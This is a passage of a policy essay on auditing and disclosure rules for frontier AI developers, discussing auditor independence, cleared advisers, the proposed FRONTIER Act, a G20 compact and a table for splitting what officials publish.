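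An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this incentive in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), using factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to pay for their own pollution audits. The researchers chose some of the factories at random, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and re-measured some of the emissions. Auditors under the old system often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited polluted less.

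Judging an AI company's safety controls is harder than measuring smoke, so honest auditors would be more likely to disagree. Still, each company under the Accord picks its own auditors, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment. Officials could copy the experiment by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that all six companies pay into.

### A seat for outside groups

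Outside groups can also join the talks, as nearly 1,000 participants did in the drafting of the EU code. If the subject is secret, they need clearance, as advisers on American trade policy have since the 1970s. These advisers, who come from companies, unions and other groups, can read confidential negotiating texts and comment on them. Their committees then report on whether each completed deal serves the country's interests. The labour committee used its report to oppose the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2015.

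Cleared advisers can object before a decision, but they can't tell the people they represent what they are objecting to. The government also chooses the advisers. In 2014 the Washington Post counted 566 of them and found that 85 percent came from companies or trade associations. A union or safety group with one seat among many may give a deal more legitimacy without having much influence on it, so it should insist on the right to publish a dissent.

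### Pending proposals

The FRONTIER Act combines several of these designs. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with colleagues from both parties. It would put oversight under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, which is a civilian post, whereas the NSA director decides which models the current framework covers. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), disclosure would work like this:

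1. Developers publish their safety documents. If they cut anything, they describe and justify the cut and send the Under Secretary the full version.
2. The very largest developers hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months. The verifier sends each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company can't soften it first.
3. The company publishes a summary and an edited copy of the report within 30 days.
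4. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can challenge a cut in that report as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to rule and may read the full text in private.
5. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence within 72 hours. From 2028, Congress gets an annual report with the names removed.

The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as an incident, even if it hurts no one, so it would probably cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It also lets a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons delay its public report on the model, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report immediately. This exception would suit early access for trusted partners.

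The bill also has gaps. A journalist or competitor could not challenge a cut. The verifiers' reports would be exempt from FOIA, but the section on incident reports has no such exemption and only requires the Under Secretary to restrict access. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for using a single line of its definitions to set up the office that would run all this.

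The bill would also make the Commerce Department responsible for both receiving confidential reports and punishing companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and disobeying would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. The Secretary would have to state the reasons and send each order to Congress, and the developer could challenge it in court. This process would be more predictable than the June order against Anthropic, but companies would still be admitting problems to the department that could suspend their models.

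The FRONTIER Act would override the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models during tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending there early that month.

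On November 30, 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could mean telling other governments or telling the public, and the two would need very different rules. The G20 works by consensus and its agreements don't bind anyone, so the United States and China would both have to accept the wording, and either could later ignore it.

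### Dividing up the framework

Officials could divide the items in the 2026 framework among three audiences based on how much each would help attackers and for how long. The table shows how this would work if they added a final date of 12 months after a review begins.

| Part | Public now | Public later | Cleared overseers now | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a covered model | Full text | Nothing left to release | Nothing extra | Developers need it to know whether the rules apply to them, and it teaches attackers almost nothing |
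| Threshold | Which abilities count | The exact score, once officials replace it | The score and the reasons for it | Developers could aim just below a known score |
| Benchmark tasks | A description of each type | Retired tasks that are no longer dangerous | All the tasks | Attackers could practise on them and developers could train for them |
| Trusted partners | How many, and in which industries | Names, on the model's release or the final date | Names and the reasons for choosing them | Thieves could target a weak partner, and overseers can look for favouritism |
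| Results | How many models officials have reviewed | Scores on the model's release or the final date, and flaws after repair | The full test report | Customers need the scores when they can buy the model |

Suppose a company submits a model on March 1, 2027, and puts it on sale on June 1. The public can read the definition at any time. In April, a congressional committee can ask why officials chose two hospitals and a water company as partners and turned down a third hospital. On June 1, officials publish the partners' names and the model's scores. If the company cancels the model instead, officials publish both by March 1, 2028.

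Publishing the definition would also let people debate it. Nolan pointed out that leaving out open-weight models would seem to exempt the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. Trump's order puts the benchmarks in a separate classified process, so the seven pages may not contain the exact threshold, which would leave officials even less to redact.

People who want private talks could object that a company can refuse a voluntary review. California can fine a developer that hides an incident, but a company that doesn't want its scores published could decline to submit its next model, and officials would then learn nothing. This is a serious objection to publishing results, especially alarming ones. It hardly applies to publishing the definition, since officials' own rules reveal nothing about a company.

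This division comes too late for people who want open talks, because the table would not show what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked officials to change in the draft. Outsiders would need a meeting register and the dated drafts to learn that. Officials who have published a neat summary may also find it easier to refuse everything else. SB 53 shows this tradeoff. It requires incident reports but removes the public's right to request them, although most of those reports would not exist without the law.

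People who want to publish the process and withhold only the dangerous details might accept the table but distrust whoever fills it in, after the government's blanket refusal in October. Under the FRONTIER Act, an appointee of the Commerce Secretary would settle disputes over redactions. The split between published and withheld material would be more credible if the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, could read the full framework and report publicly on whether each redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text.
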